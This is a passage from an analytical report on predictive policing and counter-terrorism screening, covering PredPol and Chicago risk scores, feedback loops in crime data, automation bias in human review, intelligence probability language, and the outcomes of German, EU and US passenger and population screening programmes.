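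Two of the paper's seven authors, Mohler and Brantingham, had founded PredPol, which sold the software to police, and three others sat on its advisory board. They disclosed these interests at the end of the paper, and their tables include all the figures that weaken the headline result. In a later paper, Brantingham and Mohler concede that the data are too imprecise to conclude that the algorithm reduced crime more than the analysts did. The US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions website, which rates crime programmes for officials, nevertheless presents the 7.4% as a statistically significant improvement over patrols based on analysts' predictions. An official who relied on that summary would be too confident that the algorithm outperformed the analysts.

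### Who was arrested

The later paper, *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018), uses the same trial to test whether the algorithm changed who was arrested. The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. Total arrests in each division also stayed about the same.

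Inside the boxes, however, arrests roughly doubled. In the Southwest division they rose from 102 on the analyst's days to 208 on the algorithm's, and arrests of Black people rose from 71 to 158. Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to the algorithm's better choice of places, because the number of arrests per reported crime did not rise. That explanation is reasonable, but people who lived in or passed through those blocks still saw about twice as many arrests, a heavier burden on the neighbourhood that the unchanged ethnic share of arrests does not reflect.

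The comparison also takes the analysts' maps as its standard. If the analysts already sent officers to Black and Latino areas too often, an algorithm that did the same would pass the test. The researchers acknowledge this, and add that they counted only arrests, not stops or searches. They limit their conclusion to a system that uses victims' reports of burglary and vehicle crime. They write that "pessimism may be warranted" for a system that uses arrests or personal information. Counter-terrorism models generally use personal information.

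### Scores for people

Chicago's Strategic Subject List is the best-documented system for scoring individuals in American policing. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) recounts how, in late 2013, a police commander paid an unannounced visit to Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man with no violent criminal record, to warn him against committing crimes. He was one of about 400 people the police had put on the list.

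The score estimated the chance that someone would become a "party to violence", meaning either the victim or the offender in a shooting, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). Combining victims and offenders gives a model more cases to learn from, but an officer then cannot tell from a high score whether to protect the person or suspect them. Yee's question about what a model really measures applies to this score as much as to terrorism prediction.

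*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the 2013 pilot by comparing people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were neither more nor less likely to become victims of a shooting, but they were more likely to be arrested for one. It suggests that some officers may have used the list to find suspects for unsolved shootings. The comparison was not randomised, so the groups may have differed in ways that police records do not capture.

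This result concerns what the police achieved with the list, not how well the list predicted. A model may correctly identify people in danger while the police have nothing useful to offer them. A counter-terrorism agency can likewise flag the right person and lack a useful response, as happened with the ten hijackers whom airline screening selected on 11 September.

Chicago spent ten years and $3.8 million in federal grants on this list and its successor. The police dropped the list in November 2019, before the Chicago Office of Inspector General raised concerns including unreliable scores, poorly trained officers and a lack of controls. The ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties group, says the databases came to cover more than 300,000 people, disproportionately people of colour. That is equivalent to about one in nine of the city's residents. The European Union has since banned some predictions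 of whether an individual will commit a crime.

A list in Pasco County, Florida, led to much more frequent contact with police. The Markup (2021), a news site that investigates technology, reports a newspaper's finding that deputies checked on people on the list more than 12,500 times. At least one in ten of those listed were minors. Many of these minors had only one or two previous arrests, yet deputies checked on them thousands of times. Each visit also gives deputies a chance to record another offence, which a scoring system could then count against the person.

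### Predicting crime or predicting policing

Police records contain only crimes that police learn about, so a model trained on them may reflect where officers have looked. The Markup obtained more than seven million PredPol predictions, made between 2018 and 2021 for dozens of American cities and some places abroad, after the news site Gizmodo found them unprotected online. It found that the software disproportionately targeted low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods. This shows who would face the extra policing, but not whether the predictions were wrong, because reported crime may also be higher in those neighbourhoods.

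To measure crime without using police data, Lum and Isaac estimated how many illegal drug users lived in each part of Oakland, California. They chose drug use because a national health survey covers it, and they combined the survey with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents that matches the census. The estimates were fairly even across the city, but police had recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as in places outside them.

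Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police data for every day of 2011. It would have sent officers to areas already over-represented in the records. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated rates of drug use were similar. In a second run, they assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to its data. Its predictions for the targeted areas rose further and further above those for other areas.

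In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum answers three objections from critics. The first is that PredPol does not predict drug crime. Lum replies that drugs were the offence for which an independent measure existed. The second is that PredPol uses crime reports, not arrests, but the Oakland data included reports that led to no arrest. The third is that people do not always take drugs at home, but about 65% of the incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home.

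The first two objections still limit what the study shows about PredPol. Householders usually report a burglary, whether or not an officer is nearby, but hardly anyone reports their own drug use. The 20% is also assumed, not measured. The Oakland and Los Angeles studies are compatible because they used different kinds of records. Bias is most likely to grow when police find the offences themselves.

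### How a feedback loop works

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) works out the mathematics with a simple model in which one officer covers two districts, A and B. Each morning the officer chooses a district at random, with probability proportional to its number of recorded crimes. If A has 60 records and B has 40, the officer has a 60% chance of going to A. Any crime the officer sees in the chosen district is added to its records, while nobody records anything in the other district that day.

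In the first case, crime is equally common in both districts, so a fair system would eventually divide patrols equally between them. In this system, District A has 60% of the records, so it gets about 60% of the patrols and produces about 60% of the new records, which therefore don't correct the imbalance. The split shifts by chance at first, then settles at a level that depends on the starting data and luck. With this start, A will probably end up with between 50% and 70% of the patrols.

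Now suppose that an officer has a 10% chance of seeing a crime on a day in A and an 11% chance in B. District B has 11 ÷ 21 of the crime, or 52.4%, and should receive that share of the patrols. If the patrols start out equal, B does produce 52.4% of the new records. But these raise its share of the patrols, which raises its share of the next records:

| B's share of patrols | B's share of new records | B's share after the correction |
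|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| 60% | 62.3% | 52.4% |
| 75% | 76.7% | 52.4% |
| 90% | 90.8% | 52.4% |

B's share of new records is always higher than its current share of patrols, so its share of patrols keeps growing. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run the officer goes only to B, although B has barely more crime than A.

The long-run result can take an extremely long time to appear. If each district starts with 50 records and chance variation averages out, B will not reach 75% of the patrols until the two districts have about 12 million records between them. The loop is much faster when a system discards old data, as PredPol's does, because the latest records then make up more of the total. If the system discards 1% of the records each day, as in the researchers' simulations, and chance variation again averages out, B reaches 75% in just under four years. By then the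 system holds only about ten records at any time, so chance could send most of the patrols to A instead. In practice, the starting data and the discarding of old records are therefore greater dangers than the long-run effect described in the proof.

Reports from residents weaken the loop, because they arrive from both districts wherever the officer goes. If reports are accurate and count as much as the officer's discoveries, the formula in the paper gives B 53.6% of the patrols, close to the correct 52.4%. The error grows when the districts differ more. In the paper's example of the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug crime, the formula gives one area about 60% of the patrols when it should receive 56.7%.

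The correction in the last column of the table discards some of the records. If the officer goes to B 90% of the time, the system discards 90% of the records of crimes found there and 10% of those from A. This offsets the extra records that come from extra patrols. A variant keeps every record but gives less weight to those from areas officers visit more often. Police can apply either method to the data without changing the prediction software. When Ensign and colleagues tried the correction on a simulation of PredPol, its predictions were still noisy but stayed around the correct split instead of drifting away from it.

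The method proposed by Ensign and colleagues assumes that an officer who visits a district finds crime in proportion to how much there is. They say it may fail if officers search Black residents more readily than white ones during the same patrol, or if people in one district distrust the police and report less crime.

### What carries over to terrorism

Feedback loops are a smaller danger when models forecast attacks than when they score individuals. A bombing enters the records whether or not police were watching the street, so a database of completed attacks is much like a database of crimes reported by residents. Individuals' scores often depend on what agencies find when they look, such as a suspicious contact, a false document or an extremist message on a phone.

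If border officers search 900 travellers from one community and 100 from another, and 1% of each group carry something worth recording, the database gains nine entries for the first community and one for the second. A model that learns from the number of entries will rate the first community as nine times as dangerous and flag even more of its members for searches. Dividing entries by searches shows that the rates are equal.

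An agency can make that correction only if it counts the searches that found nothing. This complicates McKendrick's proposal to delete most people's data early, although an agency could delete the names and keep the totals. Discarding records, as Ensign and colleagues suggest, would also lose valuable data when true cases are so few. SKYNET reportedly had data on seven known terrorists. Weighting records differently would keep all seven, but one unusual case could then dominate the result.

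Chicago's experience probably applies to counter-terrorism too. Shootings are far more common than terrorist attacks, and the Chicago police had years of arrest records, yet the evaluation found no protective effect. An agency that scores potential terrorists has fewer cases to learn from and fewer chances to find out whether its interventions work. It may have better intelligence on each person than the Chicago police did, so the comparison is not conclusive, but the agency should have to show that its scores lead to better results.

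Randomised trials are much harder to transfer, because there are too few attacks to count. New York had 24 attack days in nearly four years in the data that Krieg and colleagues used. Imagine two states like it, one of which acts on forecasts and cuts its attacks by half, to 12. If attacks happen independently, the standard error of the difference between two counts is the square root of their sum:

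√(24 + 12) = 6

The difference of 12 is two standard errors, which barely reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. If chance made the difference slightly smaller, a programme that had halved terrorism would appear to have failed.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a more realistic reduction of 7.4%, researchers would need about 2,800 attacks in the comparison group. At New York's rate, that would take more than 400 years. Even ordinary crime can be too rare in small areas for a trial to detect an effect. Ratcliffe's summary describes a follow-up study that tested four other designs for the Philadelphia trial on paper. Only one, which used larger patrol areas, would have been likely to detect an effect.

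Using the whole United States would make very large effects easier to detect. The same data contain 208 combinations of state and attack day, and if attacks fell by half in half of the country, the difference would be about four standard errors. But five states had nearly half of the attack days, so the result would depend heavily on which group those states were in. Switching between two methods from day to day, as in Los Angeles, would avoid that problem. But while a car thief who sees a patrol may give up for the evening, someone who has planned an attack for months can come back the next day, when the other method may be in use.

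A trial would be more feasible where attacks are frequent. Iraq had 2,466 attacks in 2017, and at that rate a trial comparing two equal groups of districts could detect a 7.4% reduction in a little over two years. It would take longer in practice, because attacks come in bursts, which makes their numbers vary more than if they were independent. The result would also come from an insurgency, and might be a poor guide to the risk from a lone attacker in a peaceful city.

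## How analysts and officials read forecasts

Agencies often rely on human review to catch a model's mistakes. For example, an officer checks the results of the American border agency's social media tool, and McKendrick proposes that a person decide on every intervention. Review helps only if reviewers can tell when the model is wrong. Some reviewers tend to accept a machine's output over other evidence or their own judgement, which is called automation bias. Others reject good advice because it comes from a model, which is called algorithm aversion.

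Trusting automated systems too much and trusting them too little have both contributed to deaths. In 2003, Patriot missile batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to errors in the automated identification system and partly to an organisational habit of relying on its automatic settings. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

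### Who follows the machine's advice

Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether each belonged to their own side or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and only seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

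Horowitz and Kahn scored participants' background in AI by combining their knowledge, familiarity and experience. Participants with the lowest scores changed their answer after about 20% of the AI's recommendations. The rate peaked at 25% among those with moderate scores and fell to 16% among those with the highest scores. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to rely on it too much, and that those who know a lot are more discerning.

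The 16% figure is less reliable than the other two because it is the published equation's result for a perfect background score of 1, and no participant scored above 0.9. At 0.9, the equation gives about 19%. On this measure, the best-informed participants were about as willing to switch as the least informed. Very few participants scored near the top of the scale, and only 25 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

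Switching is also an imperfect measure of automation bias, because it counts people who accepted good advice as well as bad. Many participants had good reason to accept any advice, since the average score in the untimed practice rounds was 2.65 out of five, and guessing would have averaged 2.5. Horowitz and Kahn defend the use of ordinary people by arguing that fairly junior personnel do this kind of work and that there is no reason to expect them to behave differently. But trained personnel could presumably do the task, so they would have less need to defer to a machine.

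Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. The cadets' practice score was 77%, and the public's was 52%. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages understate the problem because they are shares of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, according to an estimate that adjusts for practice scores, age and knowledge of AI.

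Both groups reportedly rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make aversion much more common than automation bias. This figure is probably too high, because it seems to count people as rejecting the advice when their first answer was already right and they kept it. The researchers meant to count only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant. But 702 people with five easy rounds each, and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in each round, would produce about 1,560 trials with AI advice, including those in which the AI and the participant agreed. The analysis covers 1,592 trials, which is far too many if it excluded those agreements.

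The comparison suggests that future officers are less easily misled than the public, but it does not show that their training is the reason. The cadets had chosen a military career and volunteered for the survey, which they took in 2025, three years after the public did.

Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" as when they read that testing was still under way. In the public sample, the description made almost no difference. The advisers described as well tested were wrong just as often as the others in this experiment, so even a reviewer who sensibly pays attention to testing can be misled if an agency exaggerates how well it has tested a model.

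Counter-terrorism analysts usually have more than ten seconds, although press investigations reported very short reviews for Lavender. Analysts can seldom check the answer, whereas participants could do so by looking at the wings and tail. Participants also had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. An analyst who opens a file because a model flagged it has no earlier opinion to defend, so automation bias may be stronger in practice than in these experiments.

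### When the reviewer shares the model's mistakes

Dutch police officers showed a different weakness in *Just like I thought*, an experiment by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen. Each of the 124 officers considered up to three invented cases: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each case, the officer chose one of two places to intercept the fleeing suspects, and a mock AI system recommended one. The researchers had interviewed police beforehand to learn which place officers would expect to be right. Cash machine robbers, for instance, usually escape by motorway in fast cars. The researchers randomly varied whether the system recommended the expected place and whether it explained its recommendation.

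Selten and colleagues found that police officers trusted an AI recommendation more when it matched their professional expectations, and that officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to follow it. They conclude that police follow AI advice that confirms their existing views, but the measured effect is modest. Matching recommendations scored about 0.4 points higher for trust on a seven-point scale, and even unexpected ones scored close to 5, above the midpoint. If agreement affected decisions only by raising trust, it would increase an officer's chance of following the advice from 50% to about 52%. Agreement may also affect decisions directly, since an officer who already favours a place needs little persuasion to go there.

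Selten and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc in which decision-makers were more likely to trust AI advice that fitted existing stereotypes. This kind of confirmation bias undermines human review because reviewers catch only the mistakes that conflict with their own beliefs, whereas automation bias lets through mistakes of every kind.

Suppose a model flags 1,000 people, of whom ten are attackers, about the same precision as in Taipale's example. Half of the attackers and half of the innocent people fit the reviewer's idea of a terrorist, so fitting that idea is no evidence of being an attacker. The table compares three ways of reviewing the flags. In this example, a reviewer who weighs independent evidence correctly judges about 90% of the attackers and 90% of the innocent people. A reviewer who relies on expectations approves the flags on 90% of the people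 who fit the idea and 10% of those who do not.

| How the reviewer decides | Attackers approved | Innocent people approved | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs independent evidence | 9 | 99 | 8.3% |
| Accepts every flag | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| Relies on expectations | 5 | 495 | 1% |

An auditor would quickly notice a reviewer who accepted every flag, but a reviewer who relies on expectations appears conscientious because they reject half. That reviewer clears five of the ten attackers without improving precision. The review also raises the share of innocent suspects who fit the stereotype from half to about 90%. Improving the model would not solve this problem, because the reviewer would reject flags that were correct but surprising. If the model were trained on the past judgements of similar analysts, it would flag mostly people who fit the stereotype, and the reviewer would rarely object.

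The share of flags that reviewers reject is poor evidence that human review works as a safeguard. A better test is to mix files where the truth is known into the reviewers' caseload. These should include files on innocent people who look suspicious and on attackers who do not. Agencies could also ask analysts to record their own judgement before they see the model's score. That would show whether the score changes their minds, and whether it does so when it should.

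Explanations are a popular remedy for both biases, but the evidence for them is weak. In the Dutch experiment, they had no statistically significant effect on trust. In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), a study of predictive policing with retired police officers and lay users, a combination of text and visual explanations increased the officers' trust in the system but did not improve their decisions.

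Explanations can even do harm by persuading people to follow incorrect recommendations, as happened in an experiment that Selten and colleagues cite. The risk may be greater with language models, which can write a fluent case for almost any conclusion. The mock systems in the aircraft and Dutch police experiments gave only brief advice, so the experiments' results may understate how persuasive a language model would be.

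### What "likely" means to its readers

A forecast may also pass through several readers before anyone acts on it, and its meaning can change along the way. Intelligence reports usually express probability in words such as "likely", and often state whether the analyst's confidence is low, moderate or high. Confidence here means how solid the basis for the estimate is, which is separate from the chance of the event. If an analyst puts the chance of an attack at 30%, thin evidence might widen the plausible range from 25–35% to 10–50%, but the best estimate is still 30%.

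In *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, Irwin and Mandel (2022) found that readers consistently confuse confidence with probability. Their two experiments had 481 and 624 participants, and the first included 41 intelligence analysts. Words about confidence shifted the centre of the probability range that readers inferred more than they changed its width, although they should mainly have affected the width. A reader may therefore take "low confidence" to mean that an attack is unlikely, and ignore a serious warning because its source is uncertain.

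Many participants also contradicted themselves when they translated "likely" and "unlikely" into numbers. Irwin and Mandel asked them for a best estimate of what the word meant and for the lowest and highest values it could mean, with other tasks in between. About a quarter of the experts and more than half of the non-experts gave incoherent answers, such as a best estimate outside their own range. The expert group had only 41 analysts, so the true share among analysts could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 39%. Some of them may have forgotten their earlier answer, but readers who forget within minutes how they interpreted a word will also struggle to compare two reports.

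American intelligence agencies try to prevent such confusion by assigning a numerical range to each probability term, but an experiment found that readers still did not interpret the terms as intended. Mandel and Irwin thought the experiment's scoring might have been too harsh. Their reanalysis of the data with a more forgiving measure, reported in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, supported the original conclusion.

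Words are especially unhelpful for rare threats. Chances of one in 50 and one in 50,000 are both "remote", the lowest term on the American scale, but numbers can express the difference. With the invented costs used earlier, the first would justify searching someone at every airport, while the second would not justify opening a file. Most of the analysts and most of the non-experts in Irwin and Mandel's study found numbers more informative than words. Most non-experts also preferred numbers, but the analysts were about equally divided.

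### How well people judge without a model

Some people who work with British intelligence doubt the value of predicting what individuals will do. In *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security*, Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva (2020) conclude that systems that try to predict an individual's behaviour are likely to be "of limited value" for assessing threats. They see more promise in software that gathers information about a person from many sources and picks out important items for an analyst to read. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, commissioned the study from the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, and the researchers consulted intelligence staff, police, companies, lawyers and civil society groups.

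Outsiders cannot check how far the conclusion rests on operational experience, because the interviews were confidential and the researchers removed some sensitive material in consultation with their partners. The published research that the researchers cite gives the conclusion some support. In one large exercise, many teams used rich data to predict how people's lives would turn out, and the best predictions were only slightly better than a simple model's.

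Some people close to the agencies do not share these doubts. Babuta and colleagues quote David Anderson, a lawyer who reviewed the British response to the 2017 terrorist attacks. Anderson thought behavioural analysis could find new suspects as well as reassess known ones. He thought general signs, such as personal frustration, might be useful for people already under suspicion, and he distinguished these from signs of imminent violence, such as attempts to obtain firearms. This distinction makes sense because frustration is so common.

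The alternative to a model is often an analyst's unaided judgement, which also has a poor record. Babuta and colleagues cite studies since the 1950s in which statistical forecasts usually beat unstructured professional judgement in many fields. For assessing the risk of violence, however, they report better results from methods that include some professional judgement than from statistics alone. They also want people without technical training to be able to understand a system's margins of error and question its results.

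*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) measured the judgement of 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO members and partner countries. They made over 63,000 estimates of the chance that a statement was true. Most statements concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements that participants considered 90% likely to be true were true only 57% of the time. When participants were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

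Someone who answered 50% to every question would have had a Brier score of 0.250, where lower is better. Officials scored 0.280 on average, and 68% of them did worse than 0.250. The statements they rated as more likely were true more often, so they had useful knowledge, but their overconfidence cancelled out its value. If officials were equally overconfident about suspects, 43 of every 100 people they considered 90% likely to be terrorists would be innocent.

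Officials were also too ready to believe whatever statement they were given. Friedman asked half of one group to estimate the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than Islamic State since 2010, and the other half to estimate the chance of the reverse. The two average answers should add up to 100%. Across 280 such questions they added up to 110%, so each was about five percentage points too high. An error of five points matters little when the true chance is 50%, but it would turn a 1% chance that someone is a terrorist into 6%. Nobody has shown that the bias is this large for rare threats, but the finding is a reason to ask analysts both whether a flagged person is dangerous and what else could explain the flag.

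These were quick answers to a survey, and analysts take more care over real reports. Friedman cites a study by Mandel and Barnes of 1,514 forecasts from the Middle East division of Canada's intelligence secretariat. Those analysts were underconfident, meaning their forecasts were more reliable than their stated probabilities implied. Two smaller American studies had mixed results. The survey and the Canadian study involved different people and questions, so comparing them does not prove that careful analysis prevents overconfidence, but it does show that professional forecasts are not always overconfident.

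### Training and keeping score

Even brief training can help. Friedman gave randomly chosen officials a short text explaining how overconfident earlier groups had been. They spent an average of two minutes reading it, and their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the other officials (lower scores are better). Nearly all of the improvement came from giving less extreme answers. The trained group still did worse than someone who answered 50% every time, and each official took only one survey, so whether the effect lasts is unknown.

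Longer training has also worked. Friedman describes an experiment by Kelly and Mandel in which six instructional videos made intelligence analysts' judgements significantly more accurate. In the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study with volunteers from the public, a one-hour online course improved forecasts of world events.

Using numbers does not by itself correct overconfidence. Officials in Friedman's survey who answered in words were overconfident too, and 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" were false. Writing "95%" instead would show readers what the analyst meant and let the agency check the analyst's calibration.

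An agency can rarely score suspicions about people in this way, but it could score smaller predictions that it can check within weeks, such as whether a suspect will travel to a certain country, whether two accounts belong to the same person, or whether a search will find a weapon. Analysts could make each prediction before seeing the model's output and again afterwards. Comparing the scores would show whether the model had improved their judgement or only made them more certain.

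## Results of mass screening for terrorists

Some governments have screened millions of people to find terrorists and later published part of the results. They often report how many people a programme flagged, but they usually omit the number of terrorists among them or combine it with figures for other crimes, so outsiders cannot calculate the programme's precision.

### Germany's search for sleepers

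Some of the 11 September hijackers had lived in Germany, and after the attacks German police searched the whole country for "sleepers", terrorists who live inconspicuously until they act. They used *Rasterfahndung*, a pattern-based search method that Germany had developed against terrorism in the 1970s. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 4 April 2006*, police collected data from universities, residents' registration offices and the Central Register of Foreigners, then looked for Muslim men aged 18 to 40 who were current or former students and came from Muslim-majority countries.

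In the state of North Rhine-Westphalia, these bodies handed over about 5.2 million records, of which 11,004 fitted the profile, or about one in 475. Police deleted the others by 10 December 2001. Nationwide, state police sent about 32,000 matching records to the Federal Criminal Police Office, which compared them with further files, including those on licensed pilots and on people who needed security clearance under the Atomic Energy Act. By April 2006 the search had identified no sleepers, and nobody had faced charges based on its evidence.

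The search's precision was therefore zero, as far as anyone knows. Its recall cannot be calculated because nobody knows how many sleepers there were. If there were none, even a perfect profile would have found none, but this profile was too broad to be precise in any case. Even if the national database had contained ten sleepers, 99.97% of the people in it would have been innocent.

The comparison with other files was a second stage of screening, but it could not make up for the weakness of the first. Investigators can learn from a pilot's licence what damage a man could do, but not whether he intends any. The court pointed out that sleepers are supposed to behave like everyone else, so police had no suspicious conduct to look for and had to rely on very general traits. A match with such a profile is therefore almost no evidence of guilt.

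### The ruling of April 2006

A Moroccan student at Duisburg University challenged the court order that authorised the search. Two higher courts in the state rejected his complaints, but the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in his favour. It held that the order violated his right to "informational self-determination", a person's right to decide, in principle, whether and how far to disclose details of their own life.

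The court upheld the state's police law but interpreted it more narrowly than the lower courts had. Police may carry out such a search only if there is a "specific danger" to something as important as human life or the security of the state. They need facts that show this danger, such as signs that someone is preparing an attack, and the general threat of terrorism since 11 September is not enough.

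The court objected to the search because it intruded severely on people when there was no specific danger. The search covered millions of people who had done nothing to prompt it, and those who matched were more likely to face further investigation. It also risked stigmatising foreign Muslims publicly. The search's failure was not what made it unlawful. The court said a method can be legally suitable even if it affects a great many people and produces useful intelligence in comparatively few cases.

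This reasoning partly resembles the earlier calculation of how probable a threat must be before an agency acts. The court accepted that a lower probability may be enough when the possible harm is greater, but even for the gravest threats, it still required specific facts showing a sufficient probability. Weighing only the harm of searches against the harm of a missed attack sets no minimum probability, so anyone could justify searching everybody by imagining a terrible enough attack.

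Requiring a specific danger also has a statistical advantage, because evidence of a plot in one city lets police search a smaller group in which a higher proportion are terrorists.

The ruling is also relevant to McKendrick's argument that software could protect privacy by deleting most people's data early. The court found that the search interfered with the rights of the roughly 11,000 people whose records matched, but it also considered the total number of people whose data the police had processed when judging whether the search was proportionate. On this view, early deletion makes mass screening less intrusive, but the people whose records police delete still count towards whether the screening is proportionate.

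### Passenger records in the European Union

Under a directive that EU countries had to implement by May 2018, airlines send governments the booking records of passengers on flights into and out of the EU. A national unit checks the records automatically. It compares them with databases, such as lists of wanted people and stolen passports, and it can also run a pattern-based search using "pre-determined criteria", which are rules describing suspicious travel.

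The European Commission's review of the system, *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), gives examples of these rules, which may pick out passengers who pay cash for a last-minute ticket, take a longer and more expensive route than a tourist would, or carry luggage that does not suit the length of their stay. The directive prohibits criteria based on religion or ethnic origin, so the German profile of 2001 would be illegal under it.

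In 2019 the automated checks flagged 0.59% of passengers. Staff reviewed the flags and referred 0.11% of passengers to the police or other authorities, dropping about 81% of the flags. In 2018 the figures were 0.25% and 0.04%, so staff dropped about 84%. The campaign group EDRi reports in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* that the court put the share of wrongly identified people at five in six (about 83%), which is close to the 2018 result but slightly too high for 2019.

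These percentages combine terrorism with drug smuggling, human trafficking and other serious crimes, and matches from databases with matches from rules, so none of them is the error rate of a method for predicting terrorism. Some of the dropped flags were for people who only shared a name with someone on a list. The flags that staff passed on are not all correct either, since an official only had to think the authorities should look at the passenger.

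A best-case calculation roughly estimates the precision for terrorism alone. Suppose that one passenger in 100,000 is a terrorist, as in Taipale's example, and that the software and the reviewers never miss one. At the 2019 rates, the software would flag 590 of every 100,000 passengers, and the reviewers would pass 110 of them on. One in 590 flagged passengers would be a terrorist before the review, and one in 110 after it. Some of the other 109 might be guilty of another serious crime, so the screening could be useful even if it was very imprecise for terrorism.

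The Commission illustrates the screening with six cases, one of which involves terrorism. The rules flagged a passenger who might have been travelling to a terrorist training camp. Records showed that this person had made the trip many times while trying to hide the destination, and the authorities later confirmed a link to a violent extremist organisation. The case shows that a rule can find a real suspect, but the Commission does not report how many other passengers the same rule flagged, so the rule's precision is unknown.

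National authorities also told the Commission that analysing past bookings to develop rules had been necessary for detecting drug trafficking, human trafficking and money laundering. Terrorism is not on that list, although the authorities said passenger records in general had helped against it. The omission fits the argument that patterns are easier to find for crimes with many past cases.

### Lists and patterns at German airports

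Germany counts database matches and pattern matches separately. The government's figures for 2025 are in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026), a reply to questions from members of parliament. The figures for 2024 are in an earlier reply, *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025).

| | 2024 | 2025 |
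|---|---|---|
| Passengers (frequent flyers may count more than once) | 153.7 million | 176.9 million |
| Cases flagged by databases | 207,409 | 242,427 |
| Cases flagged by patterns | 6,831 | 4,615 |
| Cases passed on after review | 89,982 | 100,406 |
| Share of flagged cases passed on | 42% | 41% |
| Actions against people on police lists | 10,426 | 12,819 |
| Arrests (included in the row above) | 1,525 | 1,556 |

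Patterns produced less than 2% of the flagged cases in 2025, or about one case for every 38,000 passengers. These cases would have made up less than 5% of those that reached the authorities even if reviewers had forwarded all of them. The system mostly recognises people and objects already on a list. Alerts for objects, a category that includes stolen passports, led to 76,204 of the referrals to the authorities that year.

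The police had already issued alerts for the people who were arrested. The arrests are a benefit of checking passengers against lists, but they are not evidence that patterns can find unknown terrorists. The government does not report how many of the 4,615 pattern cases remained after review or what they led to, so the precision of the patterns is unknown for any crime.

The results for terrorism are also unknown, because the published categories describe what the police did, not the suspected offence. Even if all 1,556 arrests in 2025 had been for terrorism, they would have amounted to 0.6% of the flagged cases. But arrests are an incomplete measure, because police may prefer to watch a terrorism suspect rather than arrest them. Observation and covert checks accounted for another 2,549 of the actions in the table.

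In October 2025 Germany had 83 active patterns, of which 53 served the federal police, 27 the customs service and three the Federal Criminal Police Office. The government did not say which crimes they target, but the large share for customs suggests that many target smuggling. Only 17 of the 83 had been in use for more than a year. Frequently replacing patterns helps the authorities keep up when smugglers change routes. But a pattern used for only a few months may never be applied to a terrorist, so the authorities have little chance of learning whether it can detect one.

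### Quiet Skies

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began its Quiet Skies programme in 2012 to find risky passengers who were not on the terrorist watchlist. Papers, Please! (2024), a campaign site on travel and privacy, explains that TSA created the programme's rules itself, independently of the lists it shares with other agencies. Passengers who matched a rule received a more thorough search at the airport. From March 2018, air marshals also watched them in airports and on flights, and noted whether they fidgeted, sweated or stared.

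A November 2020 audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that TSA had no performance goals or measures that could show whether the programme worked, according to the official summary (DHS OIG, 2020). TSA had instead set conditions for running the programme, such as a quarterly review of the intelligence behind each rule, according to the trade publication HSToday. TSA's privacy guidance barred using the data for anything beyond checkpoint searches, but the air marshals used the data anyway, and TSA did not change the guidance until April 2019.

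According to the Los Angeles Times' *TSA program kept surveilling some travelers without reason, audit finds* (2020), software faults in 2017 and 2018 also kept people on the programme's list long after TSA had stopped considering them a risk. Other people on the list escaped the extra search because airlines had left a code off their boarding passes. The audit also found that the programme led to only one passenger being refused travel in the fiscal years 2015 to 2019, according to the travel site The Points Guy.

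TSA agreed to improve its oversight of Quiet Skies but rejected the conclusion that it had not shown any benefit from the programme. Its administrator, David Pekoske, wrote that 58 travellers whom the programme monitored between 2014 and 2020 were later added to the terrorist watchlist. He calculated that people selected by Quiet Skies were about 30 times more likely to pose a high risk than passengers chosen at random.

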